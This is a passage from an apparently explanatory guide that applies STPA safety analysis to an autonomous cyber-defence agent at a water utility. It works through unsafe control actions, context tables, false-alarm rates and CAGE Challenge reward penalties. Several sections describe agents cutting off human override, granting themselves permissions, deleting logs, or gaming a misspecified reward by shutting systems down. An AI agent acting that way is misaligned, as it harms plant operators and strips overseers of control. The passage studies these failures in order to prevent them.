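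- *T(s′ | s, a)* is the chance that the network moves from *s* to *s′* after the command. It includes the attacker's progress as well as the agent's effect.
- *O(o | s′, a)* is the chance of observing *o* if *s′* is the true state.
- *P(o | b, a)* is the overall chance of observing *o*. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

This example uses invented figures and considers only the workstation. The agent starts with a 2% probability that the machine is compromised, and a clean machine has a 1% chance of becoming compromised in each five-minute interval. The sum over *s* raises the probability to 2.98% before any new evidence. The detector then raises an alert, which it does in 60% of intervals on a compromised machine and 1% on a clean one. The new probability is (0.60 × 0.0298) / (0.60 × 0.0298 + 0.01 × 0.9702), or about 65%. If the agent isolates the workstation now,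 there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the machine is clean.

The full calculation is impossible for the whole utility because its 309 machines, each either compromised or not, have about 10⁹³ possible states. Designers can track each machine separately, but doing so ignores the connections between machines. For example, if a stolen password works on forty computers, finding the attacker on one should raise the estimated probability that the other thirty-nine are compromised.

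The operators' dependence on the workstation is not part of *s*, so even a perfect belief about infection would not have saved the tank. The process model also has to cover which machines are essential, which connections are open and which earlier commands took effect. The third value in the train door example, "unknown", is useful here too, because an agent with no information about whether the operators have another view of the plant should not assume that they do.

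### When a command cuts off its own feedback

A defence agent acts on the network that carries its own commands and feedback, so isolating part of that network can cut off its feedback. In most control loops, commands do not affect the sensors. Closing a valve, for example, does not disconnect the gauge that measures the water level. In the formula, the command *a* appears in both *T* and *O* because isolating the workstation changes what the attacker can do and what the agent can observe.

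Suppose the agent isolates the workstation when the probability of compromise is 65%, and the isolation blocks the workstation's alerts as well as any new infection. If *O* still contains the old figures, in which a compromised machine stays silent in only 40% of intervals, every silent interval counts as evidence that the machine is clean. After four silent intervals, or twenty minutes, the probability falls below 5%. The agent may then give CA-5 and reconnect the attacker because its own isolation command blocked the alerts.

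With the right figures, silence is certain whether the machine is clean or not, so the probability stays at 65%. But the agent then never gets the evidence it needs to restore the connection. Somebody has to inspect the workstation, or the designers have to leave a narrow channel open for its alerts, which the attacker may also try to use.

The other commands deprive the agent of information in different ways. After CA-2, the agent on the office network receives nothing from the plant network and cannot reach the workstation to isolate or release it. Operators who have already logged in keep their view of the pumps, but a colleague starting a shift may be unable to log in because the login server is on the other side of the firewall. If the agent isolates the login server, its own account may stop working, and the tools would then reject every later command, including the CA-5 that would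 undo the mistake. If it isolates the data server, it cuts off itself, the logs and the clean images.

The tool that carries out the isolation also matters. If security software on the workstation blocks all traffic, CA-5 has to reach a computer that no longer accepts messages. If a switch disables the workstation's port instead, the agent can send CA-5 to the switch. Both appear as "isolate a computer" in the list of commands, so the analyst has to draw the tools separately to tell them apart.

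The NATO group avoids some of this by placing the agent on the machine it defends, where it can keep working after the connection fails. But the security team cannot observe or override the agent while the connection is down. At the utility, an agent on the workstation could keep responding to the infection while the workstation is isolated, but it could also further harm the only computer that runs the plant.

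### A structure that changes in operation

Each time the agent isolates part of the network, it removes arrows from the analyst's diagram. Diemert and Weber adapted STPA to self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running. They divide such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes the managed system. At the utility, the agent is the managing system, and the network and plant are the managed system. The analyst can then examine a change to the structure like any other control action.

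Most earlier methods for such systems assumed that the managing system carried out its changes as intended. Diemert and Weber analyse the managing system too. Their reference diagram divides it into a monitor, an analyser, a planner and an executor. Each is drawn as a controller, and all four share a store of knowledge as their process model. If the monitor updates that store late, the analyser may approve an isolation based on a connection that no longer exists.

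They sort changes into four types by effect on safety, and the type determines what the analyst has to look for. The examples here apply their scheme to the utility.

| Type | When it applies | Example | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety-critical functions | Collecting logs more often | Side effects, such as requests that overload an industrial controller |
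| I | Engineers have shown every option to be safe in all conditions | Choosing between firewall settings that are safe at any tank level | An option from outside the approved set, or a tool that applies one wrongly |
| II | Engineers know the options, but each is safe only in certain conditions | CA-1 on the workstation while operators have another view of the plant | Late, missing or wrong information about those conditions |
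| III | Engineers cannot list the options or show them to be safe in advance | A change the agent composes during an attack | The same problems as for Type II, plus conflicting goals and a late or missing switch to a safe fallback |

CA-1 is Type 0 on most office computers and Type II on the workstation, so the analyst has to classify each command together with its target.

Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems from the research literature. One was a wireless network of sensors that reports incidents to security staff. In one of their scenarios, interference stops some sensors from transmitting, and the planner's goals conflict, so it finds no acceptable plan and leaves the network as it is. An incident then occurs and the staff never hear of it. They found 29 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios for this system. They did not test whether the extension finds more than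 ordinary STPA would, or whether different analysts would reach the same results.

The method also assumes that the managing system has the four parts in the reference diagram. The NATO design fits this assumption well. A learned policy has no separate planner to examine, so the analyst would have to apply the questions to the policy as a whole.

Because the method is applied at design time, the utility has to consider in advance how the control structure could change. The analyst can redraw the diagram for the most important changes. The workstation, login server and data server can each be connected or isolated, and the link between the networks can be open or blocked, which makes sixteen versions. For each one, she asks which controllers have lost feedback and who could restore the missing connection. If the login server is isolated, that may have to be someone with a key to the server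 room.

### Several agents on one network

Kott and colleagues describe two ways to organise several agents. In a centralised system, a master agent makes the decisions, while the others collect data and carry out its commands. In a distributed system, the agents negotiate as equals. The master is a single point of failure. Distributed agents can keep protecting their own parts of a divided network, but they are harder to coordinate. Cheah and colleagues rejected a flat arrangement for Co-Decyber partly because information from other agents would arrive one time step late, when an agent might already have made a bad choice.

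The utility could run into this problem by buying a second agent that protects only accounts. Suppose an attacker steals an operator's password. The second agent gives CA-3, which disables the operator's account and logs her out of the workstation. Normally a colleague would log in and take over. Before he does, the first agent gives CA-2 to keep the attacker away from the plant, and the workstation loses contact with the login server. The workstation is still connected to the pumps, but nobody can use it. Either command alone would have left someone able to run the plant.

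The analyst therefore draws the two agents as separate controllers of the same network and adds an arrow for any information they exchange. If they exchange none, neither agent's process model includes the other's commands. She also records which agent has authority over each machine and account, and which agent may issue CA-5. Otherwise, one agent may keep reconnecting a computer that the other keeps isolating.

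### Commands nobody can list in advance

The five control actions suit an agent with a fixed list of commands. A language-model agent may write a new firewall rule, delete a network route or combine several tools in a way its designers never tried. The analyst cannot list every command it might produce, but she can group them by effect. Anything that cuts a computer off from those who need it counts as CA-1, whether the agent disables a port, stops the program that handles network traffic or turns off the power. Locking a user out by changing her password counts as CA-3, even though her account remains enabled.

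A sequence of commands may have an effect that none of them has alone. For example, if the workstation has two routes, only removing both isolates it. Kott and colleagues describe plans as sequences or graphs of actions, some of which depend on what the agent observes along the way. The analyst has to classify a plan's combined effect as well as its individual steps.

Some commands fall outside the five groups. One of the NATO group's examples is planting a fake password file that raises an alarm when somebody opens it. Planting the file may be harmless, but a language-model agent might also delete logs, which leads to H-5, or give itself new permissions, which may lead to H-4. The analyst adds groups for such effects even if the utility never intended to allow them.

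To find these effects, the analyst starts with the tools and passwords the agent can use, and asks what each one could change on the network. The agent's written instructions are a poor guide because they describe only what the utility wants it to do. Grouping works well for a tool that can only isolate office computers, but a tool that accepts any administrator's command could produce almost every effect on the list, as well as some she has not thought of. With a tool like that, she has to treat the agent's changes as Type III and consider what happens if the safe fallback arrives too late.

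## Finding the defensive actions that can be unsafe

For each of the five commands in the control structure, the analyst asks in what circumstances it would lead to one of the utility's five hazards. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, returns to the NATO group's trade-off between the harm an agent may do to a friendly computer and the losses if it does not act. In STPA, the analyst records the harm from acting and the harm from not acting separately, then checks whether both can occur in the same circumstances, before weighing one against the other.

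### Four types and five parts

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to commands that have a duration.

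They call the four categories provably complete, but an analyst can still miss an entry within any of them. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses separate types for too early, too late, applied too long and stopped too soon. This separation is useful because an analyst who has considered an isolation lasting too long may not think to ask whether it could end too soon. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies essentially the same four categories to a proposed flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers one aircraft into formation with another.

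The cases where giving a command is unsafe also include giving it with the wrong settings. When the agent tells the firewall to block traffic (CA-2), the rule may be too narrow and leave open the route the attacker is using. It may be too broad and stop the operators from logging in. It may also block traffic in the wrong direction, so that the plant's readings no longer reach the data server while commands from the office network still reach the pumps.

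Each UCA has five parts. The one behind the night the tank emptied looks like this:

| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | gives | CA-1 on the workstation | while the operators have no other view of the plant | [H-1, H-3] |

The analyst copies the controller and the control action from the control structure, picks one of the four types of unsafe control action, and takes the hazards from the existing list. Most of the thinking goes into the context, which can include plant conditions, the state of the network, earlier commands, or a setting such as the length of an isolation.

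向山 (2025), in a Japanese note for practitioners, defends filling in a form like this on the grounds that people who think up accidents directly from the control diagram tend to favour certain kinds and miss others. Working through the combinations fairly mechanically makes the result more complete and easier to justify to others.

### The agent's unsafe control actions

The agent is the controller in every entry below, and "TBD" again stands for an unknown limit.

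| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-1: isolate a computer | UCA-1: The agent does not isolate a computer while an attacker controls it [H-2] | UCA-2: The agent isolates the workstation while the operators have no other view of the plant [H-1, H-3] | UCA-3: The agent isolates a computer more than TBD minutes after an attacker takes control of it [H-2] | UCA-4: The agent keeps an essential computer isolated after it is clean [H-1] |
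| CA-2: block traffic between the office and plant networks | UCA-5: The agent does not block the traffic while an attacker on the office network is sending commands to the industrial controllers [H-2] | UCA-6: The agent blocks the traffic while operators starting a shift still have to log in [H-1, H-3] | UCA-7: The agent blocks the traffic before it has reconnected a workstation that is isolated and clean [H-1, H-3] | UCA-8: The agent ends the block while an attacker still has a password for the plant network [H-2] |
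| CA-3: disable an account | UCA-9: The agent does not disable an account while an attacker is using it [H-2] | UCA-10: The agent disables an operator's account while she is the only operator on duty [H-1, H-3]. UCA-19: The agent disables an account on a supplier's network that the utility has not authorised it to touch [H-4] | UCA-11: The agent disables an account after the attacker has used it to create another [H-2] | UCA-12: The agent leaves an operator's account disabled after the attacker has lost access to it [H-1] |
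| CA-4: rebuild a computer from a clean image | UCA-13: The agent does not rebuild a computer while it contains malicious code that only a rebuild can remove [H-2] | UCA-14: The agent rebuilds a computer while it holds the only copy of the plant's settings [H-5] | UCA-15: The agent rebuilds a computer before anyone has saved the evidence on it [H-5] | Not applicable |
| CA-5: restore a connection | UCA-16: The agent does not restore the link between the networks when no attacker remains and operators need it to log in [H-1, H-3] | UCA-17: The agent reconnects a computer while the attacker still holds an account on it [H-2] | UCA-18: The agent reconnects a computer before the security team has closed the weakness the attacker used [H-2] | Not applicable |

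Eighteen of the twenty cells have entries. One cell has two, and a longer analysis would add more, because Leveson and Thomas set no limit on the number of UCAs of each type. UCA-19 is out of sequence because the analyst added it last, after she listed the UCAs that lead to each hazard and found none for H-4 in her first draft. *An STPA Primer* includes such a list for HTV, the Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. The check is quick, and a hazard with no UCAs usually means that the analyst has stopped too early.

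Nine of the nineteen entries lead to H-2, and four of those nine are failures to act. If the utility responded to the empty tank by making the agent more reluctant to act, it would make these four more likely.

### What some of the entries reveal

UCA-4 is easy to overlook because nothing alarming happens on a clean computer that stays isolated. It needs the word "essential" to connect it to a hazard, because when an ordinary office computer is left isolated, an employee loses working time, which isn't on the utility's list of losses. The opposite mistake, ending a timed isolation too soon, belongs in the same cell.

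An analyst could reasonably leave that cell empty. When a controller starts something with one command and stops it with another, Leveson and Thomas treat both commands as discrete and ask whether the controller gives the stopping command too late. UCA-4 would then become a late CA-5. The utility's analyst keeps it under CA-1 because an isolation command can carry its own time limit, in which case the isolation ends without CA-5. Either arrangement covers the problem, provided she does not leave it out of both rows by assuming that it is in the other.

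Only the security team can end UCA-12, because the agent has no command to re-enable an account. If the agent disables the account on a Friday evening, the operator may still be locked out on Monday. When the agent can issue a command that it cannot undo, someone who can undo it needs to be available.

Even rebuilding a computer, which looks like the safest of the five commands because it replaces infected software with clean software, can be unsafe. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, lists returning a system to its last known good state among an agent's possible responses. It also calls for the agent to record incidents and learn from them. Both are sensible, but UCA-15 arises when the agent rebuilds the computer before recording the incident. This destroys the evidence, so the attacker may use the same route again the next day.

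UCA-17 can occur even after a rebuild has removed the attacker's code from a computer. The stolen password still works, so the attacker can log in as an employee as soon as the agent reconnects the machine. The context for UCA-17 therefore has to mention the account as well as the computer. In UCA-4, "clean" must mean that the attacker has no remaining way in, because otherwise the agent could avoid UCA-4 by committing UCA-17.

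Leveson and Thomas recommend checking every cell marked "not applicable". CA-5 is a single event, and an early or late reconnection already belongs in the timing column. CA-4 is less obvious because a rebuild takes time and could stop halfway, leaving a computer that does not start. The HTV analysis has a similar case in its duration column, where the spacecraft's capture stops before it is complete. But the utility's agent has no command to stop a rebuild. If a rebuild stops halfway, the cause is something like a power cut or a damaged image, and the analyst will treat it as a safe command that the tools carried out badly.

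UCA-2 should stay in the analysis even though the security team can override the agent. Leveson and Thomas keep such entries because STPA examines the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work or may not be enough. Nobody would deliberately design an agent to blind the operators just because a person might reverse its action. 向山 allows an analyst to drop a UCA that plainly cannot occur in reality, if she records her reasons. That is reasonable for a command that the agent has no physical means of sending. The possibility of an override is a poor reason to drop UCA-2, because it depends on someone answering the telephone, even in the middle of the night.

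### Context tables

The table above depends on the analyst thinking of the right contexts. John Thomas's chapter in *An STPA Primer* describes a more systematic method. The analyst chooses a command, lists the variables that affect whether it is safe, and writes down every combination of their values. For each combination, she then judges whether giving the command would be unsafe and whether withholding it would be.

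The variables come from the hazards. For CA-1, H-2 depends on whether an attacker controls the computer, and H-1 depends on whether the computer is essential and whether a backup can do its work. These three yes/no variables give eight contexts. The table assumes that a backup takes over fully.

| Compromised | Essential | Backup available | Is withholding CA-1 hazardous? | Is giving CA-1 hazardous? |
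|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes [H-2] | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes [H-2] | Yes [H-1] |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes [H-2] | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes [H-2] | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes [H-1] |
| No | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No | No |

In three contexts, withholding isolation is hazardous but isolating the computer is safe. In one context, the reverse is true. Both choices are safe in three others. In the remaining context, where the computer is compromised and essential and has no backup, both choices are hazardous. For the workstation, giving CA-1 without a backup also leads to H-3.

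In the top four rows the utility is already in a hazardous state, because an attacker controls one of its machines. Thomas says the table should record what the command does to that situation, so the existing hazard is not enough to mark both columns "yes". Withholding CA-1 is hazardous because it leaves the attacker in control. Giving CA-1 ends the attacker's control over the network, so it is hazardous only if it causes another hazard.

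An analyst whose table had "compromised" as its only variable would arrive at the agent's original rule, which isolates any computer running malicious code. The table would have two rows, each with an obvious answer. Adding the other two variables reveals both contexts in which isolation is harmful. Thomas also points out that a controller cannot choose safely between contexts it cannot tell apart. The agent's process model must therefore also include which computers have a working backup.

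Each variable should be as general as the decision allows. In Thomas's train door example, "emergency" covers fire, smoke and toxic gas, because all of them require the passengers to get out. "Compromised" likewise covers any means by which an attacker controls the computer. The values must also include every possibility. A door can be partly open as well as open or closed. A backup can also be partial, such as a spare screen that displays tank levels but cannot send commands to the pumps. Adding "partial" as a third value would increase the table to twelve rows, and the utility would have to decide whether seeing the tank without controlling it is enough.

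The table's rows describe the real state of the network, in which an attacker either controls the computer or does not. The table therefore has no "unknown" value, although the agent will often not know whether a computer is compromised. The analyst considers this uncertainty when looking for the causes of a UCA.

Thomas adds columns for timing. If the computer is compromised, essential and backed up, the agent is right to isolate it but can still do so too early. The operators may need a few minutes to move to the backup, and isolating the computer during those minutes leads to H-1 and H-3. This UCA is missing from the main table. Leveson says in the *Primer* that when she and her colleagues applied Thomas's method to their own earlier tables, they always found missing entries. But the method cannot supply a variable that the engineers never considered or correct a wrong judgement about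 a row.

A context table with ten yes/no variables would have 1,024 rows, too many to judge one at a time. The analyst can merge rows where a variable makes no difference. A computer that is not essential needs no backup, so the eight rows for CA-1 reduce to six. The analyst can also write general rules and have software fill in the rows. Thomas says this technique has produced tables with hundreds of rows from a few rules. Two rules are enough for CA-1: leaving a compromised computer connected leads to H-2, and isolating an essential computer without a backup leads to H-1. Software can also report rows that no rule covers or where two rules conflict. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* lists PASTA among several tools that support STPA.

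### The context with no safe command

Simple logic shows why the agent cannot resolve the conflict. Let *c*, *e* and *b* be true when a computer is compromised, is essential and has a backup. Let *W* be true when withholding CA-1 is hazardous, and *G* when giving it is hazardous. The table reduces to:

$$W = c, \qquad G = e \land \lnot b$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Now let *R* be any rule for the agent, true in the contexts where it must isolate the computer and false where it must not. To prevent both hazards, the rule has to meet two conditions:

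$$W \Rightarrow R, \qquad G \Rightarrow \lnot R$$

If withholding isolation is hazardous (*W*), the agent must isolate (*R* is true), and if giving it is hazardous (*G*), the agent must not (*R* is false). When the computer is compromised and essential and has no backup, *W* and *G* are both true, so *R* would have to be both true and false. More training or a better detector would not resolve this conflict, because even an agent with perfect information would have only two choices, both hazardous. A suitable rule exists in the other seven contexts.

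A fourth variable could help by marking when the tank is full enough, and the plant quiet enough, for a short isolation to be tolerable. But when the tank is nearly empty, the conflict is as bad as before, and an attacker who has been watching the readings can choose to attack then.

If the utility instead required a security officer to approve any isolation of the workstation, she would have the same two commands and face the same two hazards. Thomas notes that the entries in a context table apply whether the controller is a human or a program. The officer might think of another option, such as sending a colleague to read the gauge on the tank, which would give the operators another view of the plant. The utility would do better to arrange this before the attack than to rely on someone thinking of it at the time.

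The *Primer* has a similar conflict in its train example. If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, opening the doors may injure passengers, but keeping them closed traps people with the fire. To keep the dangerous combination as brief as possible, Thomas suggests two measures outside the door controller, namely giving passengers a way into the next carriage and having the brakes stop the train.

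The conflict also occurs in a nuclear power plant, where a valve isolates a leaking steam generator from the rest of the steam system. The *Primer* lists leaving the valve open during a leak as unsafe, because radioactive material may escape or the reactor may overheat. It also lists closing the valve during a leak as unsafe if the other cooling systems are inadequate. The leak corresponds to the infection. The other cooling systems correspond to the backup, because each must be able to do the work of the part that is isolated.

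For the utility, too, the solution is to change the design, such as by adding a second way to run the plant, so that every essential computer has a backup. Until then, the utility can only choose which hazard to accept, and it should record that choice as a known risk. If it leaves the choice to the agent, the decision will depend on which penalty the supplier happened to set higher during training.

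### Commands that are unsafe only in combination

A context table examines one command at a time, so it can miss harm that two commands cause together. Suppose the security team can override the agent only from two office computers, which are both essential and back each other up, and both become infected. In the table, each computer is compromised, essential and backed up, so the agent should isolate it. Once the agent has isolated both, nobody can override it, which is hazard H-3.

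If the agent isolates the computers one after the other, the analyst can include the earlier command in the UCA's context: "The agent isolates one of the security team's two computers while the other is already isolated [H-3]." The remaining computer then has no backup, so it moves to the row where both choices are hazardous. If the agent decides on both isolations at the same moment, neither computer is isolated when it checks. This wording does not cover that case, so the analyst needs a UCA for the pair of commands.

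Two controllers make combinations more likely. On the night of the infected file, the operators might phone a member of the security team, who reconnects the workstation so that the operators can see the tank. The agent detects that the code is still running and isolates the workstation again. He reconnects it, and the agent isolates it again. If the agent takes about two minutes each time, as Microsoft's software did at QNET, the operators can see the plant only during those short intervals, when the attacker also has access. Each controller is doing its job, but together they expose the utility to H-1, H-2 and H-3 in turn.

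Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, begin with the ways human teams work together, such as settling roles, changing who has authority and helping one another complete a control loop. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT, builds on this to search for unsafe combinations of commands. The method looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. At the utility, these could take the following forms:

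- Gap: the agent and the security team each leave it to the other to reconnect the login server.
- Overlap: both can isolate and reconnect the workstation, as in the example above.
- Transfer: the security team hands control to the agent at the end of the day, halfway through a rebuild.
- Mismatch: the agent's settings allow it to disable operators' accounts, but the security team's procedures reserve that decision for a manager.

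The number of combinations makes this analysis difficult. Two controllers with five commands each, any of which they may give or withhold, have 1,024 combinations before the analyst considers context. Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction to keep this manageable. The utility's analyst could do something similar by hand, first asking whether neither, one or both controllers give a command, then examining the details only where the answer matters. In a case study of piloted and unmanned aircraft working together, Kopeikin found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case, and Kopeikin both developed and applied the method.

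Agents may also act on each other. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) describes an imagined battlefield in which a friendly agent quarantines or destroys another that the enemy has compromised. This is a reasonable response to a compromised agent, but two healthy agents that did it to each other could leave the network with no defence agent. An analyst will miss this combination of actions if the control diagram shows agents controlling only computers and not each other.

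### Mistakes in writing the entries

The context of a UCA should describe the true situation, for example that the operators have no other view of the plant. A common mistake is to give a cause instead, as in "The agent isolates the workstation when it believes the operators have a second screen." Words such as "believes" and "because" are the usual signs. The mistake becomes obvious when the analyst turns the entry into a constraint, since no agent can follow the instruction "do not isolate the workstation when you are mistaken about the second screen." A false belief is only one possible cause of the UCA, and the analyst will need to consider others. Hobbs and colleagues differ in counting unsafe feedback as a UCA, but they too keep the explanation separate, in a written rationale for each entry.

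Another mistake is to write "wrongly" or "inappropriately" where the context should be. A security engineer will take "The agent wrongly isolates the workstation" to mean that the workstation was clean, while a plant operator will take it to mean that she could not see the tank. On the night of the accident, the security engineer would say that the agent had done nothing wrong. One test is to give the sentence to two people and ask each to describe the situation. If their answers differ, the context is missing. It is also missing from "The agent isolates the workstation, causing the tank to overflow", which describes the result but not the circumstances in which the agent should have behaved differently.

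The analyst can usually delete a UCA that she can't link to a hazard in brackets, such as "The agent isolates a clean office computer." Before she does, she should ask why it seemed worth writing down. If the computer belongs to the chemist who checks the chlorine readings each morning, it should be on the list of essential machines. If the harm fits none of the five hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise her to revise the list of hazards.

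Analysts working on a defence agent are especially likely to overlook commands the agent fails to give, because they are looking for damage the agent causes. This omission leaves an empty "not given" column and, later, a list of constraints that all begin "The agent must not". An agent that was switched off would satisfy all of these constraints while leaving the attacker in control of the workstation.

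## Explaining how an unsafe defensive action comes about

UCA-2, in which the agent isolates the workstation while the operators have no other view of the plant, can happen whether or not an attacker controls the workstation. If one does, the agent has no safe command, because the operators have no backup view. If the workstation is clean, the agent can safely do nothing, and each reason it might isolate the workstation anyway is a loss scenario for the analyst to identify.

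### Four places to look for a cause

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) begins the analysis with four broad scenarios, which place the fault in the controller's decision, its feedback, the delivery of the command, or the response of the controlled process. Analysts who instead check the control loop against a list of possible flaws tend to find the ones they already had in mind. The table applies the four scenarios to UCA-2 with a clean workstation and, for comparison, to UCA-1, in which the agent does not isolate a computer that an attacker controls.

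| Where the fault lies | UCA-2, clean workstation | UCA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent's inputs correctly show that the workstation is clean and the operators have no other view, but the agent isolates it | The agent's inputs correctly show the attacker, but the agent does not isolate the computer |
| Feedback | The agent's inputs do not show one or both of these facts, and the agent isolates the workstation | The agent's inputs do not show the attacker, and the agent does nothing |
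| Delivery | The agent does not give CA-1 for the workstation, but the workstation receives it | The agent gives CA-1, but the computer never receives it |
| Response | The workstation receives no CA-1, but drops off the network anyway | The computer receives CA-1, but stays connected |

In the bottom two rows the agent behaves correctly and the harm still occurs, so a better agent would not prevent it.

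The analyst then asks what could cause each scenario. For a faulty decision, Thomas suggests looking at the controller's responsibilities, decision rule, process model, way of interpreting inputs and operating mode, and at any other inputs it receives. The utility may have told the agent to isolate any machine within a minute of an alert, regardless of later evidence. The decision rule may default to isolation when two detectors disagree, or an attack on the office network an hour earlier may have switched the agent into a stricter mode. The security team may also have ordered it to isolate every computer that runs a certain program, forgetting that the workstation runs it too. That order is an unsafe control action by another controller, so the analyst adds it to her list and looks for its causes as well.

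Faulty feedback is more likely at the utility, because the control structure gives the agent no information about whether the operators can see the tank by other means. Thomas's list of common causes includes feedback that is missing from the design, late, wrong, incomplete, contradictory or too plentiful to use. When feedback is missing, the process model keeps its initial value. If the supplier set "backup available" to "yes" by default, it stays "yes" for the workstation until somebody changes it.

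Thomas asks for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. On the Mars Polar Lander, the touchdown sensor worked as specified, so a touchdown signal meant that vibration had exceeded a certain level. The useful question is what besides landing could shake the legs that hard. The utility's analyst can reason the same way. If the detector worked as specified and reported malicious code on a clean workstation, something on the workstation must have behaved like malicious code, possibly a contractor's remote update to the pump software. The analyst may well not know about such updates, and Thomas expects specialists, here the plant's maintenance staff, to supply such answers.

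A command can reach the wrong computer by accident. Suppose a technician set up an office computer by copying the workstation's disk, so that both have the same identifier in the security software. When the agent sends a command to isolate the office computer, the workstation may receive it. A second agent or a member of the security team could also send CA-1 to the workstation without involving the first agent.

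The workstation may even cut itself off, because some security software could block all traffic as a precaution when it loses contact with its management server. If the utility's software did this and that server were on the office network, CA-2 would isolate the workstation even though nobody had given CA-1. The analyst would probably miss this if she looked only for reasons the agent might give CA-1.

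Thomas lists more than a dozen projects, from nuclear power to car software, and reports that the scheme found previously overlooked scenarios in all of them. He concedes that it takes longer to teach and may or may not take longer to use. Thomas invented the scheme, and his account does not show how many scenarios it missed. For the utility, it is enough that a reviewer can see at once if the analyst has left one of the four rows empty.

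### False alarms on an ordinary day

Even a very good detector can give the agent misleading feedback. Suppose the utility's detector examines 10,000 events a day, of which 5 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These figures are invented, and separate from the earlier ones for the agent's belief about the workstation.) On an average day, the detector raises about 5 correct alarms (0.99 × 5 = 4.95) and about 10 false ones (0.001 × 9,995 = 9.995). If the agent isolates a machine at every alarm, it isolates a healthy machine about two thirds of the time.

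In general, the share of alarms that are wrong is

$$\frac{f\,(N-m)}{d\,m + f\,(N-m)}$$

where *N* is the number of events, *m* the number of malicious ones, *d* the share of malicious events that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a tiny *f* produces more alarms than the attacks do. The result depends heavily on *m*, which the detector's designers do not control:

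| Malicious events among 10,000 | Correct alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 500 | 495 | 9.5 | 2% |

If the agent isolates machines on a single alarm, it will nearly always be right during a large attack and nearly always wrong on a quiet day. A trial that consists mostly of simulated attacks would therefore make the detector look much better than it will be on most days.

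Microsoft claims 99% precision for its attack disruption, meaning that 99% of its alarms are correct. To match that with 5 malicious events a day, the utility's detector could wrongly flag only about 5 in every million harmless events, or one every 20 days. A detector that catches 99% of attacks may have far lower precision, and a buyer could easily confuse the two figures.

If the false alarms fall evenly on the utility's 309 machines, one reaches the workstation about once a month. A security team that releases ten healthy machines a day may also start releasing machines without looking closely, including the infected ones. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also let more attacks through and so make UCA-1 more likely.

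### Rewards that leave out a loss

A learned agent may isolate the workstation even with perfect information if its training did not penalise doing so. The CAGE Challenges, public contests in which defence agents protect a simulated network, show how designers set such penalties. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has organised them since 2021. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, five agents defend parts of a network that supports military drones while simulated users go about their work.

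An agent can examine a computer, set up a decoy service, remove malicious programs, restore a computer to a known good state, or block and allow traffic between zones. Restoring resembles the utility's CA-4, blocking resembles CA-2 and allowing resembles CA-5. The agents begin with no points and can only lose them. These are some of the penalties while the mission in operational zone A is active:

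| Zone | A user's own work fails | A user cannot reach a service | The attacker disrupts a service, or a user reaches a compromised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Restricted zone A | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Operational zone A | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Operational zone B | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The penalties determine how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. An agent that prevents one disruption but causes two tasks to fail ends up one point better off at headquarters but ten points worse off in operational zone A. A restore takes five time steps, during which the computer's user cannot work, so the penalty for that user's failed tasks alone can reach 5 points at headquarters and 50 in operational zone A.

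This improves on a reward that counts only infections. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) warn in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems may shut them all down. In the CAGE network, that would make every user's work fail, and the agent would lose many points.

However, the CAGE scheme does not account for some of the utility's losses. The penalty depends on the zone and the phase of the mission, so losing a computer that has no backup incurs the same penalty as losing any other in its zone, which is one way UCA-2 can arise. There is also no penalty for restoring a computer before anyone has recorded how the attacker got in, so the agent would not learn to avoid UCA-15. If the utility copied the table row containing the zero for its plant network, the agent would incur no penalty when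 operators could not reach the login server, and therefore none for UCA-6.

These gaps are acceptable in the contest because TTCP wrote the penalties for a scenario about a drone base. They become a problem if a supplier trains a product on penalties like these and a utility assumes the product avoids every loss on the utility's list.

Adding more penalties can also go wrong. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues note in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) that agents in the second CAGE Challenge lose points for restoring a host because this disrupts the host's operation. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared agents trained on that contest's detailed rewards with agents trained on a much simpler reward. The simple reward gave one point for each step in which no machine was compromised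 and the attacker had got no further than the ordinary users' part of the network. They trained each version 25 times and tested every resulting agent over 1,000 simulated attacks.

The agents with simple rewards restored machines less often, although restoring carried no penalty of its own. They also left slightly fewer machines compromised, an average of 1.29 compared with 1.41. Bates and colleagues argue that detailed rewards weigh different harms against each other arbitrarily and can push agents towards riskier behaviour.

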